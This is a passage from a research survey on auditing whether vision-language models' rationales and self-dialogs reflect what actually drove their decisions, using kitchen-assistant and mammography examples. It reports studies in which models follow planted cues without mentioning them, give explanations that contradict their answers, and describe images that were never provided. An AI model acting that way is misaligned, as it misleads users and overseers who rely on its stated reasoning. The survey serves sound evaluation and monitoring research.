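| Its rationale from the run without the hints, with the answer removed | 1 |

Swapping in a better rationale raised the score from 3 to 30, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the answer from the rationale. Giving the model the answer alone worked better than giving it the rationale, and the model adopted that answer in all 50 cases, including the 12 where it was wrong. These results don't show that the model follows its reasoning. They also don't prove that visual reasoning is useless to the model, since the edited rationales consisted mostly of generic strategies.

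A self-dialog never contains the verdict, so it is less prone to this problem. The exception is a compound question that nearly restates the instruction, like LLaVA's question about the soil, the seedling and the trowel. Flipping the answer to such a question is close to telling the VLM what to decide, so the auditor should report those cases separately.

#### Text that overrides the image

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text the same and changes the image. After a model reasons about one image, the researchers replace it with a similar image that has a different correct answer. They then add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested 15 open models on 800 pairs of images, mostly from mathematics benchmarks.

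Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it started with the replacement image, but only 34.1% after the swap. Models trained to reason at length did worse than their ordinary counterparts. For Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy fell by 48.3 points in the reasoning version and 17.9 points in the ordinary one. When the models answered from scratch, they had similar accuracy on the original and replacement images, so the replacements were not much harder.

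These results are strong evidence that earlier text can determine an answer even when the image contradicts it. The form of the test also matters, since Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking recovered to 85.4% when a user asked it in a separate message to look again. The self-dialog ends with a new question that begins "Based on the image and above information", which may encourage a VLM to use the image more than continuous reasoning does. An auditor should therefore flip answers in the same prompt format as the deployed system.

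### Withholding the photograph at the decision step

The next test gives the VLM the original dialog without the photograph. If the verdict stays the same, the dialog may be enough to reach it, but the VLM may also have a default verdict for that instruction. The auditor can check by withholding the dialog as well. Four queries cover every combination, as in this invented case:

| Success likelihood | With dialog | Without dialog |
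|---|---|---|
| With photograph | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without photograph | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Removing only the dialog (0.94) or only the photograph (0.92) barely matters, but removing both brings the VLM down to 0.50. Either source is enough without the other, so the small changes don't show that the dialog or the photograph has no influence. In a case like this, there may be no single answer to which one drove the decision. If the figure with both removed were 0.93, the VLM would be classifying the step as done with no evidence.

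A verdict that changes without the photograph usually means the dialog left something out, such as whether the tomatoes are cut. But the VLM may also behave oddly because the prompt refers to an image that isn't there. A blank image or an unrelated photograph keeps the usual format, but the unrelated photograph also supplies evidence that the step is not done.

#### Blocking access partway through

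Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used a more precise method on open models in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* They blocked the internal connections between the model's answer and the image from a chosen point onwards, kept everything the model had already computed, and measured how much accuracy fell.

In a counting task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B needed the image while reading the question but not while giving a direct answer. When it reasoned step by step, blocking the image near the start of the response lowered its accuracy. Blocking the image after 32 tokens caused about two-thirds of that loss, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused little.

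Blocking the image did no harm when the researchers supplied a written list of every object's colour, because the text already contained the facts the question required. It did do harm when the list left out the colours, or when the text offered only a correct answer to an earlier question. For example, a model that had correctly named the quadrant with the yellow star still needed the image to count the green objects there. This suggests that in a self-dialog, a VLM will rely less on the photograph once the answers cover everything the verdict depends on.

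Osaka and colleagues warn that accuracy can stay the same even when image information is present and used. Individual answers can change in both directions and cancel out, and information from the image can reach the answer by other routes. Even when the written text was identical, the effect of blocking access to the image depended on whether the model had been able to use the image while processing the question. An auditor who wants a decision based only on the text should therefore rerun the whole decision prompt without the image instead of blocking access near the end.

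#### Decisions that were already made

A VLM may also have reached its verdict before it generated any questions. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of 18 VLMs as they reasoned. They found that the models tended to commit to an answer early and then reinforce it through their reasoning, which they call answer inertia.

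The self-dialog makes this easy to check, because the system already computes the success likelihood after every answer. The auditor only has to compute it once more, before the dialog starts. If the likelihood was 0.94 at the start and never fell below 0.90, the dialog probably did little to determine the verdict. The questions may still have been good and have confirmed a correct initial estimate.

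### Editing the evidence in the photograph

If a rationale cites tomatoes in the bowl, the auditor can edit only the tomatoes out of the photograph. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) automates this by extracting the visual concepts from an explanation, editing the image to change them, and scoring whether the model's answer and explanation change accordingly. On 120 questions, it found substantial gaps in the faithfulness of several VLMs.

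With a self-dialog, the auditor has to decide what to do about the old answers. Rerunning the dialog on the edited photograph measures the full effect of removing the tomatoes. Keeping the old dialog measures only the effect that reaches the decision directly from the photograph. A third version combines the original photograph with the new dialog, to isolate the effect of the text. Here are invented results for 100 cases that the VLM originally judged successful:

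| Photograph | Dialog | Verdicts that change to "mistake" |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | New | 80 |
| Edited | Old | 25 |
| Original | New | 60 |

The tomatoes evidently affect the VLM's decision, mostly through the dialog. If the last two figures were swapped, the dialog would still correctly name something that mattered, but the VLM would be getting it mostly from the photograph. In both cases, "the tomatoes are in the bowl" is a reasonable explanation of the VLM's decision. A mismatched photograph and dialog may confuse the VLM, so these two figures are rougher than the first and need not add up to it.

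Even if the rationale drove the decision, the verdict may stay the same because the edit failed or because the photograph contains other good evidence. A verdict can also change because the edit accidentally altered something else in the image, so the auditor should include edits to irrelevant objects that are similar in size.

### Groundedness, consistency and sensitivity

The study of visual persuasion by Lee and colleagues shows that a rationale can do well on some tests and less well on others. The VLMs decided whether an image would persuade people of a message, and four people rated each image to provide the labels. The researchers kept only images on which at least 75% of the votes agreed, and used about 206 examples for each test.

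They scored each rationale as 0 or 1 on three properties:

- Groundedness is whether the image supports the main claims in the rationale. GPT-6 Astra was the judge.
- Consistency is whether the decision follows from the rationale. GPT-5 judged this from the text alone.
- Sensitivity is whether the model becomes less sure of its decision when an edit weakens the evidence it cited.

For sensitivity, GPT-5 turned the rationale into an editing instruction and an image editor carried it out. If the original decision is y, the original image I, the edited image I′ and the message m, the change is

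Δ = log P(y | I, m) − log P(y | I′, m)

The score is 1 if Δ is above zero, even if the decision does not change. Only sensitivity involves an intervention, since consistency corresponds to answer–rationale agreement and groundedness corresponds to a strict form of visual fidelity.

The researchers then trained four small VLMs on rationales written by larger models. For comparison, they trained versions with a reward only for correct final answers. The table gives averages over the four models. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

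| Measure | No training | Reward for correct answers | Training on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 56.5% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| Groundedness | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Consistency | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

Training on rationales raised groundedness by about 18 points and consistency by about 9, but lowered sensitivity by about 9. Lee and colleagues think the training examples explain the drop in sensitivity. They had instructed the larger models to cite varied evidence from both the overall scene and specific details. This gave the small models many accurate details to mention, but some had little bearing on the decision, so editing one of those has little effect. The gain in consistency is less surprising, because the larger models had the correct label when they wrote the rationales, so the text nearly always supported it.

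#### How large the trade-off is

Sensitivity fell from 82.1% to 70.0% for Qwen and from 79.5% to 57.2% for LLaVA, but rose from 63.4% to 69.3% for Gemma. The paper's own results for Gemma contradict its statement that the untrained version was the most sensitive for all four models.

The control edits make the trade-off even less clear. A model's confidence often falls by chance after any change to an image, and the sensitivity score counts every fall, so Lee and colleagues also made visible edits meant to leave persuasiveness unchanged. These control edits lowered confidence 54.4% of the time in the four untrained models and 46.7% of the time in the models trained on rationales. Subtracting these rates from the sensitivity scores leaves about 21 points for the untrained models and 19 for the trained ones. Three of the four models still lost some sensitivity with training, but Gemma's gain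 nearly offsets their losses in the average.

Very small changes in confidence don't explain the scores. Requiring Δ to exceed 0.1, a fall in probability of roughly 10% (from 0.90 to 0.81, for example), lowered no score by more than 3.5 points. Failed edits are a bigger concern. In a check by three annotators, only 74.9% of the edits had changed the image's persuasiveness in the intended direction.

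Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot show that a decision causally relied on the stated rationale. Sensitivity tests whether the cited evidence affects the decision, but the evidence can do so without the rationale playing any part. The study still gives good reason not to substitute groundedness and consistency for an intervention.

### Whether evidence supports the right answer

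A model can base its decision on a piece of evidence and still use that evidence wrongly. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) describes a picture in which a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. The observation that the woman's umbrella is red should not affect the answer to a question about the boy's umbrella, but it should make "red" more likely if the question is about the woman's.

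The researchers built a benchmark of 28,000 such problems, CROSS-Bench, and used 960 of them for a full set of interventions. Each problem has two to five possible answers. They compared the model's probabilities with and without an added observation in three situations: when the observation is relevant, when it concerns the wrong object or property, and when the question changes so that the evidence supports a different answer. For the last situation, they measured

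Transfer = rise in the newly supported answer / rise in the original answer when its own evidence was added

with a maximum of 1. Suppose evidence about the boy's umbrella raises "blue" by 0.30. After the question and the evidence switch to the woman's umbrella, "red" rises by 0.15. Transfer is then 0.5. A similar ratio, leakage, measures how much of a rise "blue" still gets after the switch.

They tested several ways of combining the same observations with the initial probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These two had similar accuracy:

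| Method | Accuracy | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained combination | 84.58% | 0.072 | 0.657 |
| RIVET, the researchers' method | 83.33% | 0.651 | 0.205 |

Without added observations, the model's accuracy was 64.90%. The more accurate method raised this by nearly 20 points but was much worse at moving support to the right answer. Most of its effect stayed with the original answer after the evidence no longer supported it. Four published VLMs designed to reason with image regions had accuracies of 71% to 75% and transfer of 0.41 to 0.50.

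Part of the transfer could come from the new question instead of the evidence, because both change at once. A further test kept the new question fixed and varied only the evidence. With RIVET, relevant evidence raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.229 on average, while evidence about the wrong object or property raised it by 0.022. This suggests that most of the effect comes from the evidence. The experiments use observations supplied to the decision step, not rationales that a model wrote for itself, so they reveal little about how faithful ordinary written reasoning is.

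An auditor could borrow the idea for self-dialogs. The answer "Yes, there are tomatoes in the bowl" is evidence of success if the instruction is to add them, but of a mistake if the instruction is to take them out. The auditor can keep the photograph and dialog and change only the instruction in the decision prompt. For each instruction, the auditor should record the success likelihood without the dialog, to separate the dialog's effect from that of the new wording. If the same answer pushes the VLM towards "success" under both instructions, the VLM is reacting to the word "Yes" and not to what the answer means for the task.

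### Whether a model follows the rule it states

Another approach is to ask a VLM for its rule and then test the rule on images. Nemitz and colleagues did this with their question about what share of an object must have a colour for the object to count as that colour. They made 20,000 images from line drawings of 220 objects and 25 shapes, colouring between 0% and 100% of each drawing. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red ant, and others an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. The shapes had no usual colour.

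A VLM that sets the threshold at X% follows its rule if it names the colour of any object that is at least X% coloured and says "white" for the rest. No answer is objectively right around the middle of the colouring range, so the test can measure rule-following separately from correctness.

The five VLMs followed their rules less often for objects than for shapes. When objects had their usual colours, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed their rules as little as 40% of the time at some levels of colouring, and Qwen3.5-9B fell to nearly 20%. Four of the five models gave the usual colour for 15% to 25% of objects with no colour at all, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A gap of 5 to 32 percentage points between shapes and objects in their usual colours remained after the researchers adjusted for the greater number of black lines in the drawings of objects.

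The rules were also unstable. With the image present, the threshold in Qwen3.5-9B's stated rule rose from about 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones. Because the rule changed with the image, it was of little use for predicting the model's next decision.

The researchers gave a sample of the same images to 173 people. People who stated their threshold before the task set it at 60% on average, but their answers switched from "white" to the colour at about 33%. At some levels of colouring, only about 30% of their answers followed the stated rule. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. When the researchers inferred the thresholds from people's answers instead, more than 80% of answers followed the rule.

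That explanation is plausible, but it overstates how clearly people and VLMs differ in the paper. Anyone who answers consistently will follow a threshold inferred from their own answers. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B also tended to overestimate the coloured share, which may explain some of their violations. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5-mini, which estimated the share accurately and still broke its rule. People also treated objects and shapes alike, so their knowledge of ants and strawberries did not seem to interfere.

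The auditor could ask the kitchen assistant what share of the tomatoes must be in the bowl before the step counts as done, then show it photographs with different shares in the bowl. If a verdict broke that rule, the auditor would know that the rule doesn't govern the verdicts, but not what does.

### Planting a cue

The last test adds something that should not affect the decision, such as a note on the countertop with "done" written on it. If the verdict changes, the auditor checks whether the rationale mentions the note. If the verdict stays the same, the VLM may have disregarded the note or failed to detect it, and the auditor learns nothing about whether its ordinary rationales are faithful.

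Rahimiakbar and colleagues used marks in the image and hints in the question that pointed to a particular wrong answer. The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded in the polygon experiment, first to the marks alone and then to the marks plus a text hint for the same wrong answer.

| Cues | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 (88%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
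| Marks and text hint | 49 of 50 (98%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

An auditor who counted only unmentioned cues would see a large improvement, even though the model had become slightly easier to mislead. The explanations were also less complete than the 12% suggests. Of the 49 that accompanied a wrong answer, 35 mentioned only the text hint and eight mentioned the marks. The auditor therefore needs a separate count for each cue.

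Asking the model to acknowledge cues did not stop it from following them. On 40 matched scenes, a prompt that first asked for visual evidence and acknowledgment reduced the number of unmentioned cues from six to zero, but the model still followed the cue in 39 scenes. Attributing the hint to an earlier annotator who might be wrong did not help either. In 49 scenes, the model followed the cue 43 times whether it was given that warning or only the marks.

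The results varied a lot by model and task. GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned the cue. It resisted the cue in all 48 cases with recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cue in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned it every time. These groups are small, so they are better evidence that both behaviours occur in recent models than of how common either is.

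If a standard self-dialog doesn't mention a cue in the photograph, that is only weak evidence that the cue didn't affect the decision. The questions are written without the photograph and the answers are one word long, so the VLM has almost no way to report the note on the countertop. The auditor should instead look for answers that change when the note is present.

### The case for dialogs that come first

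A cue can also act through the rationale without appearing in it. Suppose the note leads the VLM to answer "Yes, the tomatoes are in the bowl" about an empty bowl, and that answer leads it to the verdict "success". The dialog is incomplete because it doesn't explain the false "Yes", but it does contain the step that led to the verdict. The auditor can test this by replacing the false answer with the one from the run without the note. If the verdict goes back to "mistake" while the note is still in the photograph, the note affected the verdict through the dialog.

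*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that omitting a hint that changed the answer is not enough to prove a language model's rationale unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava tested rationales that one common measure classifies as unfaithful because of this omission. Many of these rationales were faithful by other measures, including more than half for some models. When the models could produce more text, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Unmentioned hints could also change an answer through the written reasoning. The paper does not claim that all such reasoning is faithful.

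Evidence suggests that self-dialogs affect decisions too. LLaVA's accuracy rose when Storks and colleagues changed only how it generated and chose its questions, then retuned its settings. Experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that earlier text may sometimes have too much influence. It is therefore unfair to treat a dialog that feeds into a decision as if the VLM invented it afterwards.

*Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* used counterfactual tests to compare explanations generated before and after the answer, and found that those generated after it were more faithful. Putting the rationale first therefore does not guarantee greater faithfulness. Scores were generally high, but some explanations were still unfaithful. A dialog can influence a verdict in ways its content doesn't reveal, for example if the VLM reacts to the number of "No" answers.

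Whether the rationale drove the decision matters more or less depending on what the auditor wants to know. If a rationale says that the tomatoes are in the bowl and the photograph shows an empty bowl, the verdict is worth rechecking even if the rationale had no influence on it. Barez and colleagues likewise support using written reasoning for communication and monitoring. But an auditor who wants to predict how the VLM will behave in a different kitchen needs to know what drove the decision. If the VLM bases its verdicts on the steel countertop, a rationale about tomatoes won't help the auditor predict what it will do when the countertop is wood.

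## Sorting cases and recognising a fluent rationale that misleads

An auditor with 2,000 dialogs has no time to flip answers and edit photographs for all of them. Sorting the dialogs first makes it easier to choose a suitable check for each. Storks and colleagues sort LLaVA's dialogs by mean relevance, reference-adjusted informativeness and decision error, which is how far the success likelihood is from complete certainty in the true label. If the true label is "success" and the success likelihood is 0.30, the decision error is 0.70.

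A decision can be right even when its decision error is high, because the decision threshold can be far from 0.5. An auditor should therefore record separately whether the reported decision was right.

### Eight dialogs and their faults

The table sorts eight example LLaVA dialogs that Storks and colleagues describe. It uses the adjusted version of informativeness, which uses the true label. The last column lists a suggested next check for each case.

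| Instruction | Decision | Relevance | Informativeness | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a sink brush from the kitchen slab | "Success", right | High | High | None visible; one question about the brush's location settles the case | Flip the answer and ask for the decision again |
| Fold the cut piece of cloth | "Mistake", right | Low | High | None visible; the person is not working with a cloth | Confirm that the photograph shows no cloth |
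| Put the bolt remover in the lawn tractor | "Mistake", right | High | Near zero | LLaVA keeps rephrasing one question and mostly answers "Unsure" | Ask about each object separately |
| Paint the stone | "Mistake", right | Low | Low | The only question is whether the person is wearing a shirt | Ask for the decision without the dialog |
| Tighten the screw | "Mistake", wrong | Low | Low | The questions are about protective gear | Ask about the screw |
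| Drop the bottle of mustard on the countertop | "Mistake", wrong | High | High | The answers put the bottle on both the countertop and the floor | Compare the answers in pairs, then check both against the photograph |
| Put the trowel in a bin | "Mistake", wrong | High | Strongly negative | LLaVA misses a small trowel that blends into the background | Repeat the question with an enlarged part of the photograph |
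| Put the bottle in the cabinet | "Success", wrong | High | Strongly negative | LLaVA reports a bottle in a cabinet, but the photograph shows neither | Ask another VLM what the photograph shows, without naming either object |

Accuracy alone can hide a decision that the dialog does not support, as in the "Paint the stone" example. The person in the photograph is painting a wood molding, so LLaVA's decision of "mistake" is correct. But LLaVA asked only about a shirt and was unsure of the answer. Nothing in the dialog mentions stone, wood or paint. LLaVA may have recognised the wood from the photograph, or it may tend to answer "mistake" when it has little evidence. Asking for the decision without the dialog, and then without the photograph, would help to distinguish these explanations.

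Discarding every dialog with low relevance would also discard some sound arguments, as the cloth example shows. In that short dialog, LLaVA asked whether the person was working with a piece of cloth and answered "No", which is enough to rule out success. The question scores low because a "Yes" would have proved little about whether the cloth was folded.

LLaVA missed the trowel and invented the bottle, so the two errors need different checks. Enlarging part of the photograph may reveal a missed object, but it is less useful for an invented one because the auditor has no region to enlarge. For an invented object, it is better to ask the second VLM an open question such as "What is in this photograph?", which does not suggest a bottle.

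### Cases that look the same without the true label

Without the true label, an auditor cannot calculate decision error, and informativeness loses its minus sign. The eight cases then fall into four groups.

| Relevance | Plain informativeness | Cases | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sink brush, mustard, trowel, bottle in the cabinet | One right, three wrong |
| High | Near zero | Bolt remover | Right |
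| Low | High | Cloth | Right |
| Low | Low | Stone, screw | One right, one wrong |

The hallucinated bottle dialog is in the same group as the sink brush dialog, which is the best of the eight. Storks and colleagues describe the trowel and bottle dialogs as relevant but uninformative. That description depends on the label, and in a deployed kitchen assistant both dialogs would score as highly informative.

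The two groups with a single case are no safer. If the photograph had contained a cloth and LLaVA had failed to detect it, the model would have given the same "No" and received the same scores. A string of "Unsure" answers could precede a wrong decision about the bolt remover just as easily as a right one.

The auditor can still separate some of these cases. The mustard dialog contradicts itself, so reading it is enough to raise doubts. The trowel and bottle dialogs are consistent and support LLaVA's decisions, so only a check against the photograph can expose them. The auditor also has to look at the photograph for the stone and the screw, because neither dialog contains useful evidence about the task.

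Storks and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a range of behaviours, so three wrong decisions out of four is not an estimate of the top group's error rate. An auditor could have people label 100 random cases from each group, which would estimate that group's error rate to within about 10 percentage points.

Training on coherence makes the sorting harder. In the version of LLaVA that combined training, coherence ranking and example-based questions, the dialogs that a reader would immediately distrust, those scoring low on both measures, almost disappeared, but about 36% of decisions were still wrong. An auditor who looked only for irrelevant questions would have found very few of the wrong decisions.

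### Answers and reasons that are wrong together

Many systems give an answer, a confidence score and a reason in one response, without a dialog. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these three outputs agree with one another and with the image. In one task, the models had to assign a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale from 0 to 6 for reporting mammograms. Category 1 means the mammogram is normal, and category 0 means the patient needs further imaging.

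The researchers asked four VLMs to choose a category, score every option from 0 to 100 and explain the choice in one sentence. They included "None of the above" so that a model could decline to choose. A program then worked out which category each explanation supported, and it agreed with a human annotator on 80.8% of 120 explanations.

The main results come from 5,106 BI-RADS questions in the RSNA data, a large collection of screening mammograms. The answers and explanations usually agreed. In fewer than 5% of cases, the explanation pointed to the right category when the answer was wrong. But both were wrong in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. No model matched the 59.4% accuracy of always choosing the most common category. On a second task, judging breast density, the answer and explanation were both wrong in 52% to 67% of cases.

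Nam and colleagues treat cases where the answer and the explanation are both wrong as agreement, which is a little generous. Their definition requires only that neither matches the label, so an answer of 2 with an explanation that supports 4 would also count. The prompt also makes agreement easy, because the model names a category before it writes the reason. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest share of cases with both wrong, but it chose "None of the above" for 62.8% of the real mammograms, so many of its errors were refusals rather than misreadings.

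#### Replaced, blank and missing images

The researchers then repeated the questions with an unrelated photograph, a blank grey image or no image, which made "None of the above" the right answer. The table gives the share of BI-RADS questions for which each model chose that answer, and the last column gives the average over the three conditions.

| Model | Answer and reason both wrong, real mammogram | "None of the above", real mammogram | "None of the above", no valid mammogram |
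|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 56% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 83% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 13.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92% | 62.8% | 91.7% |

MedGemma gave the most accurate BI-RADS answers of the four, but it assigned a category every time, even when there was no mammogram. Its average confidence in the category it chose stayed at about 95 out of 100. An auditor who tested it only on real mammograms would not have discovered this.

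Lingshu declined only when it received an unrelated photograph, not when the image was blank or missing, so a test needs more than one kind of replacement image. Qwen's 91.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because Qwen often declined even when it had a real mammogram. Of the four models, only InternVL's refusals depended strongly on whether there was something to read.

For a kitchen assistant, the equivalent test is to run the dialog on a blank image and on a photograph of a street. If the VLM still answers "Yes" when asked whether there are tomatoes in the bowl, that answer is weak evidence of tomatoes in kitchen photographs too.

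#### Reordered options

In another test, the researchers kept the mammogram the same but shuffled the answer options and added new ones, such as "Not Assessable". Depending on the model and task, 40% to 99% of answers changed. On BI-RADS, MedGemma changed 77% of its answers and InternVL changed 57%. Most changes were from one wrong answer to another.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the choices depended on the arrangement of the options and not on the mammogram. This is probably right for much of the effect, but the test both reordered the options and added new ones. Qwen changed 99% of its BI-RADS answers, and in 56% of all cases it switched to "None of the above" or one of the new options. Shuffling the original options without adding any would isolate the effect of order. Rewording the question changed only 5% to 22% of BI-RADS answers.

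An auditor can reverse the questions in a self-dialog, which has no list of options to shuffle. A VLM that answers "Yes" to "Are there tomatoes in the bowl?" should answer "No" to "Is the bowl empty?" If it answers "Yes" to both, it may simply favour "Yes".

#### A right answer that contradicts its reason

The correct category for one mammogram was 0. InternVL chose 0, but its explanation described the breast as normal, which corresponds to category 1. MedGemma also described the mammogram as normal and chose category 1. Measured by accuracy, InternVL did better on this case, although only MedGemma's answer followed from its description.

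The program that compared answers with explanations also counted InternVL's response as consistent, because the explanation named category 0. Nam and colleagues write that the findings in the explanations often do not justify the category. A program that picks out category names cannot measure how often this happens. An auditor could remove the category from the explanation and check, with a reader or an entailment model suited to medical text, which category the remaining description supports.

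MedGemma's response is also flawed. Its conclusion follows from its description, but the label suggests that the description missed something. An auditor needs to check both the logic and the label, because checking only the logic would clear MedGemma and flag InternVL, while checking only the label would do the opposite.

#### Whether larger models do better

All four models in the study are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose open models of similar size so that others could reproduce the work. These models' error rates are therefore a poor guide to the strongest current systems, which may read mammograms much better.

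Frontier models, not just small ones, also describe absent images. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that they readily produced detailed descriptions and elaborate reasoning, including signs of disease, for images that nobody had provided. They also scored well on general and medical benchmarks without any images, but their scores dropped markedly when the prompt told them that they had no image and should guess. An auditor running a missing-image test should therefore leave the image out without saying so, since a deployed system would not tell the model that an upload had failed.

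### People who judge an answer without the image

An auditor can run all these checks, but a user often has only the answer and the explanation. *Believing without Seeing* includes an experiment on this situation, in which participants received a question about an image, a VLM's answer and its explanation, but not the image. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure.

The main experiment used 100 questions from A-OKVQA, half of which LLaVA had answered correctly. Thirty participants saw each version of the display and judged ten answers each, giving 300 judgments per version. They did not know that half of the answers were wrong. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each incorrect one. A timer kept them from answering before they had time to read the explanation.

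Some participants also received a score for visual fidelity (the share of visual claims that a check confirms), a score for contrastiveness (how far the explanation favours the chosen answer over the others), both scores, or their product. A control group received a random number instead. The product and the random number were both described as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct. Accuracy in the table excludes "unsure" responses.

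| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| Explanation and random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| Explanation and visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Explanation and contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Explanation and both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
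| Explanation and product | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% |

People accepted about six in ten wrong answers when they saw only the explanation. Adding the product raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points.

The random score also lowered acceptance of wrong answers, by 10 points, even though it contained no information. People who received it were more often unsure and rejected more right answers, so it seems to have made them warier in general. The product lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 5.4 points more than the random score did. With 150 judgments of wrong answers in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

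The product improved accuracy, though, while the random score did not. Compared with the random score, it raised accuracy by 10.3 points and halved the share of right answers that people rejected. Its clearest benefit was therefore that people could be more sceptical of weak explanations without rejecting good ones. They still accepted 45.3% of the wrong answers.

The participants were adults with university degrees who were not shown the images. Blind and low-vision people, for whom the scores are partly intended, may have more practice at judging such descriptions. On VizWiz, visual fidelity raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.7%, but the 11.1-point improvement for the product applies only to A-OKVQA.

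#### The label on the score hardly mattered

The researchers then showed the same numbers under different names. With the product, accuracy was 70.2% when the display called it confidence that the explanation was correct, 67.5% when it called it a measure of how accurately the explanation described the image, and 68.5% when it called it a measure of how well the explanation ruled out the other choices. Acceptance of wrong answers stayed between 44% and 46%.

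People apparently treated each number as a general rating of the answer, which is a reason for caution about displaying coherence scores in a kitchen assistant. Many users may read "Relevance: 95%" as meaning that the decision is very likely to be right, and a more precise label may not prevent this. The study did not test coherence scores, so a developer would need to check how users interpret them before displaying them.

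Describing the results of a check in words sometimes worked better than showing a score. When the display listed a few visual details that the check had confirmed and a few that it had not, accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 62.9% for the visual fidelity score alone, and acceptance of wrong answers fell from 58.7% to 45.3%. For contrastiveness, listing the other answers that the explanation also supported gave an accuracy of 61.3%, lower than the 64.1% for the score.

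#### Explanations made people more willing to decide

In a follow-up experiment, participants judged each answer three times, first from the answer alone, then with the explanation, and then with the explanation and a score. On A-OKVQA, the share of "unsure" responses, averaged over seven groups, fell from 71% with the answer alone to 24% with the explanation.

Accuracy among the remaining responses rose only from about 59% to 60%. The explanations helped people who had been unsure do somewhat better than guessing. But the number of people willing to give a verdict more than doubled, and about four in ten of those verdicts were wrong. With the scores, "unsure" responses fell to about 7% and accuracy rose to about 63%.

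### When explanations persuade and when they help

Work on text-only models points to a similar risk. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each group had 25 people, who judged four right and four wrong answers.

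| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 60.4% in both groups. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could be chance. A safer conclusion is that one-sided explanations did little to help people reject wrong answers. Including an argument against the answer is easy to do and deserves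 a larger test.

Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model, which had no part in finding the answer, wrote the one-sided argument afterwards. A reader's sense of having understood a model is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

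#### Readers who can examine the image

Experts who have the image might do better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Those given GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis without this reasoning.

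This is the best evidence here that explanations can help, but it does not clearly show that they helped the radiologists catch errors. GPT-4's diagnoses were themselves more accurate with step-by-step reasoning (80% against 75%). When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. The benefit of the reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong.

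The format mattered a great deal. Some radiologists received a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. Listing alternatives therefore does not necessarily give doctors a reason to doubt the top answer.

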